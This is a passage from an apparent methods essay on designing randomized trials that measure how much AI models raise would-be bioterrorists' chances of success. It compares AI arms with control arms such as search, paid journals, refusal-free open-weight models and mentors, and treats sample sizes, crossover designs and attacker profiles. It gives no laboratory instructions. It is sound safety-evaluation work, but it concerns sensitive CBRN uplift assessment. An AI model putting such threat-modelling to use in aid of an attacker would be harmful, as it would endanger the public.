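A negative interaction means that AI and the mentor partly substitute for each other, perhaps because both explain the same things, so adding the second helps less. If the group with both had reached 65%, the gain with a mentor would have been 30 points and the interaction +10, which would make AI and the mentor complements. That could happen if the mentor caught the model's mistakes or demonstrated techniques that the model could only describe.

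Which attackers to worry about depends partly on whether AI substitutes for a mentor or complements one. If it is a substitute, it helps isolated attackers most. If it is a complement, a trial on novices working alone will understate what AI adds for a group that includes a specialist.

Researchers should decide before they see the results whether to measure AI's effect as a difference or a ratio, because the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 20% of participants succeed with neither AI nor a mentor, 40% with AI alone, 35% with a mentor alone, and 60% with both. AI adds 25 percentage points with a mentor and 20 without one, so AI and the mentor look like complements. But AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.7 with a mentor and by 2 without one, which makes them look like substitutes. A very good mentor can also make AI look redundant by leaving little room for improvement.

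An interaction is hard to measure because it is a difference between two differences. In a trial with four equal groups, its standard error is twice that of the average gain from AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing an interaction takes about four times as many participants as testing a main effect. With the figures in the table and 160 people, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would extend about 29 points on either side of the estimate. Detecting a true interaction of −10 points with the usual 80% power would take about 2,700 people.

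The same 160 people would give a much more precise estimate of the average gain from AI, with a margin of about 15 points, roughly the same as in a two-arm trial. But that average applies to a group of attackers in which exactly half have mentors, and there's no reason to think real attackers divide that way.

### One AI arm and four control arms

A factorial design quickly becomes unmanageable as resources are added, since four resources require 16 groups. Comparing several control arms with the same AI arm requires fewer groups.

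An experiment might model a novice attacker who works alone and has several thousand dollars. Researchers don't know how this person would spend the money, so each control arm represents a different possibility. All the control arms have internet search. One has only search, and the other three each have one addition: paid journals, an open-weight model without refusals, or a mentor. The AI arm has search, the same open-weight model and the new model under test.

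Everyone in the AI arm contributes to four comparisons, while each control contributes to one. It therefore makes sense to put more people in the AI arm. With *a* people in the AI arm and *c* in each of *k* control arms, the variance of each difference is roughly proportional to

1/*a* + 1/*c*

For a fixed total number of people, this is smallest when *a* = *c* × √*k*, so with four controls the AI arm should be twice the size of each control arm. A trial with 160 people would have about 53 in the AI arm and 27 in each control arm. Researchers could assign people in blocks of six, with two places for AI and one for each control. Recruiting two more people would make the arms exactly 54 and 27.

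Spreading people over five arms costs a lot of precision. These are the approximate margins for one comparison between the AI arm and a control arm, with 160 people in total and success rates near 50%:

| Design | People in the AI arm | People in each control arm | 95% margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two arms | 80 | 80 | ±15 points |
| Five arms, AI arm doubled | 53 | 27 | ±23 points |
| Five arms of equal size | 32 | 32 | ±24 points |
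| Four separate two-arm trials | 20 in each trial | 20 | ±31 points |

The margin of error is 1.5 times as wide as in the two-arm trial. Matching the two-arm trial's precision would take 360 people, because the required sample grows with the square of that ratio. The smallest difference the trial could detect with 80% power rises from about 22 points to 33.

Compared with five equal arms, doubling the size of the AI arm makes comparisons with that arm only slightly more precise, and it makes comparisons between two control arms less precise (a margin of error of about 27 points instead of 24). Equal arms may be better if researchers want to know what share of a mentor's benefit AI reproduces, because that calculation also depends on the difference between the mentor arm and the search-only arm.

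Suppose 25 of the 54 people in the AI arm succeed, or 46%. The results might look like this:

| Control arm (invented results) | Successes out of 27 | AI arm's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search only | 5 | 28 points | 8 to 48 |
| Search and paid journals | 7 | 20 points | −1 to 42 |
| Search and an open-weight model | 10 | 9 points | −13 to 32 |
| Search and a mentor | 11 | 6 points | −17 to 28 |

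The trial gives good evidence that the two models together help more than search alone, but it can't show whether the new model adds anything to the open-weight one. It also doesn't establish that AI is as good as a mentor, because the interval includes a shortfall of 17 points.

The four comparisons share one AI arm, which creates another weakness. If that arm happens to contain unusually able people, all four comparisons will overstate the benefit of AI, so they aren't independent evidence.

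Researchers should fix the main comparison before seeing the results. A sensible attacker would choose the most useful resource, which is a reason to compare AI with the best-performing control arm, but picking that arm afterward introduces a bias. If all four control arms had a true success rate of 30%, the highest observed rate would average about 39% by chance. Comparing AI with that arm would understate uplift by about nine percentage points.

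### Comparing experts with themselves

Recruiting 160 novices is feasible, but recruiting as many virologists probably isn't. Experts are still worth testing because they know what to ask a model and can recognize many of its mistakes, so they may benefit from a new model before novices do. If so, a company that waits for novices to succeed will get its warning late. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons program also relied on people with scientific training, not novices.

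However, there are far more untrained people than trained biologists. If the ratio is 1,000 to one, and members of both groups are equally likely to want to cause harm, each trained attacker would have to be 1,000 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk. This is a reason not to replace novice trials with expert ones, though it doesn't defeat the case for early warning.

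Experts also differ widely. A recent graduate and a professor with 20 years in the laboratory both count as experts, and a small trial could easily put more of the professors in one arm. A stratified crossover design reduces this problem. Researchers first group them by degree and years of experience. Within each group, half do one task with internet search and then a similar task with AI, while the others start with AI. Each task should appear equally often with and without AI, in case one task is harder.

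Each expert then serves as their own control, so stable differences in ability cancel out. If scores have variance σ² in both conditions, and the correlation between an expert's two scores is ρ, the variance of the estimated gain from *N* experts is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / *N*

A two-arm trial with *N* experts in total has a variance of 4σ²/*N*, so the crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people for the same precision. If ρ is 0.6, a crossover with 20 experts is as precise as a two-arm trial with 100.

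The main objection to testing the same experts with and without AI is that they remember what they learned. Suppose AI raises scores by 20 points, but experts who use it first keep ten of those points when they return to ordinary search. Their measured gain is only ten points, while those who started with search show the full 20, so the average measured gain is 15. Drug trials can leave a gap between treatments until the first drug has worn off, but experts may remember a useful explanation indefinitely.

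Researchers can reduce carryover by making the two tasks depend on different knowledge. If the tasks differ too much, though, experts' scores on them will be only weakly correlated (a low ρ), which loses much of the advantage of testing each expert on both. Having everyone start with search prevents AI use from improving the control results, but then any improvement from ordinary practice is counted as a gain from AI. Comparing only the first tasks is safer, but with 20 experts it leaves ten people per arm, too few to support firm conclusions.

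The design works best for help that mostly ends when access ends, such as having a model look something up. It's a poor choice for an expert-access control, because people are supposed to keep what a mentor teaches them. For the same reason, it doesn't suit novices who spend weeks learning laboratory techniques.

### Where the profiles break down

The resources assigned to each attacker profile are judgments that can go out of date quickly. In early 2024, LaLonde and colleagues thought a graduate student in biology would have little or no use for a chatbot because the student already knew more than it could offer. By 2026, Anthropic was reporting that PhD-level experts wrote better protocols with its models.

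Even a careful profile may be ambiguous. Zhang's example of a radicalized graduate researcher has little experience with AI beyond basic consumer interfaces, yet Zhang rates this person's AI skill at the second level, which describes people who can run their own models. The choice of level affects the control arm, because a person at the second level could use an open-weight model privately, while a person at the first would depend on someone else's website.

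Experts also disagree about which attackers matter and how likely they are to succeed. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* recommends combining national security expertise with numerical estimates, partly to expose such disagreements. It considers only individuals and very small groups trying to start an epidemic, and leaves state programs to a separate analysis. A 2023 analysis by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, divided users only into the scientifically naive and the knowledgeable. Recruiting for two broad groups is easier, but this division puts graduate students and weapons specialists in the same group.

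Testing teams instead of individuals reduces the sample size, because each team provides only one result. Dividing 160 people into teams of five gives 32 teams. With five arms, the margin of error for each comparison would be about 52 percentage points, and with two arms it would be about 35. Running the five-arm design with 160 teams would take 800 people. Strangers who meet for a study may also work together less well than an established group, in which case the baseline would be too low.

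Nobody can realistically simulate a state program, with its large staff and years of work. Success within a few weeks is also the wrong measure. According to LaLonde and colleagues, specialized AI tools for biology might not let a state build anything it couldn't build otherwise, but could shorten the work. If AI cut a program that would have succeeded anyway from five years to four, uplift measured by final success would be zero.

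Experiments with small teams of specialists can still measure how much time AI saves on particular steps. The control teams would need access to other experts, since LaLonde and colleagues expect a state's scientists to ask coworkers about unfamiliar subjects. The results couldn't be added up to estimate the time saved on the whole program, because saving a month on one step doesn't shorten the program if another step is causing the delay.

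### Which arms to keep on a small budget

A small trial should usually study one type of attacker. Dividing 160 people among four types, with an AI arm and a control arm for each, leaves 20 people per arm and a margin of error of about 31 points for the difference in success rates between two arms. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 Anthropic trial that divided 30 experts among three arms and found no significant uplift. If the arms were equal in size, the margin for such a difference would have been up to 44 points.

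The paid-journal control should be the first dropped from the five-arm design. It costs little, but free pages and preprints already give a novice much of the same information. The mentor control should go next, because mentors for 27 people would cost about $146,000 at the rates assumed earlier, and a lone attacker may not have a mentor anyway. It should stay if the trial is meant to test whether AI can replace a mentor, or if it concerns an attacker with a trusted accomplice.

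That leaves the AI arm, the search-only control and the control with an open-weight model, which are enough for the two comparisons recommended earlier. With 160 people, the square-root rule would put about 66 in the AI arm and 47 in each control arm, giving a margin of error of about 19 points.

When a trial has money for only two arms, the better control depends on the decision it will inform and on what earlier trials have found. If a policy compares models with the tools of 2021, the better control is search without AI. For a release decision about written tasks, the open-weight model is usually better, because novices with AI have already beaten novices with search alone by a wide margin. In laboratory work, the largest trial found no significant gain over search on its main outcome, so a laboratory trial of a newer model should start with the search-only control. If the newer model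 adds little to search, a control arm with better resources can wait.
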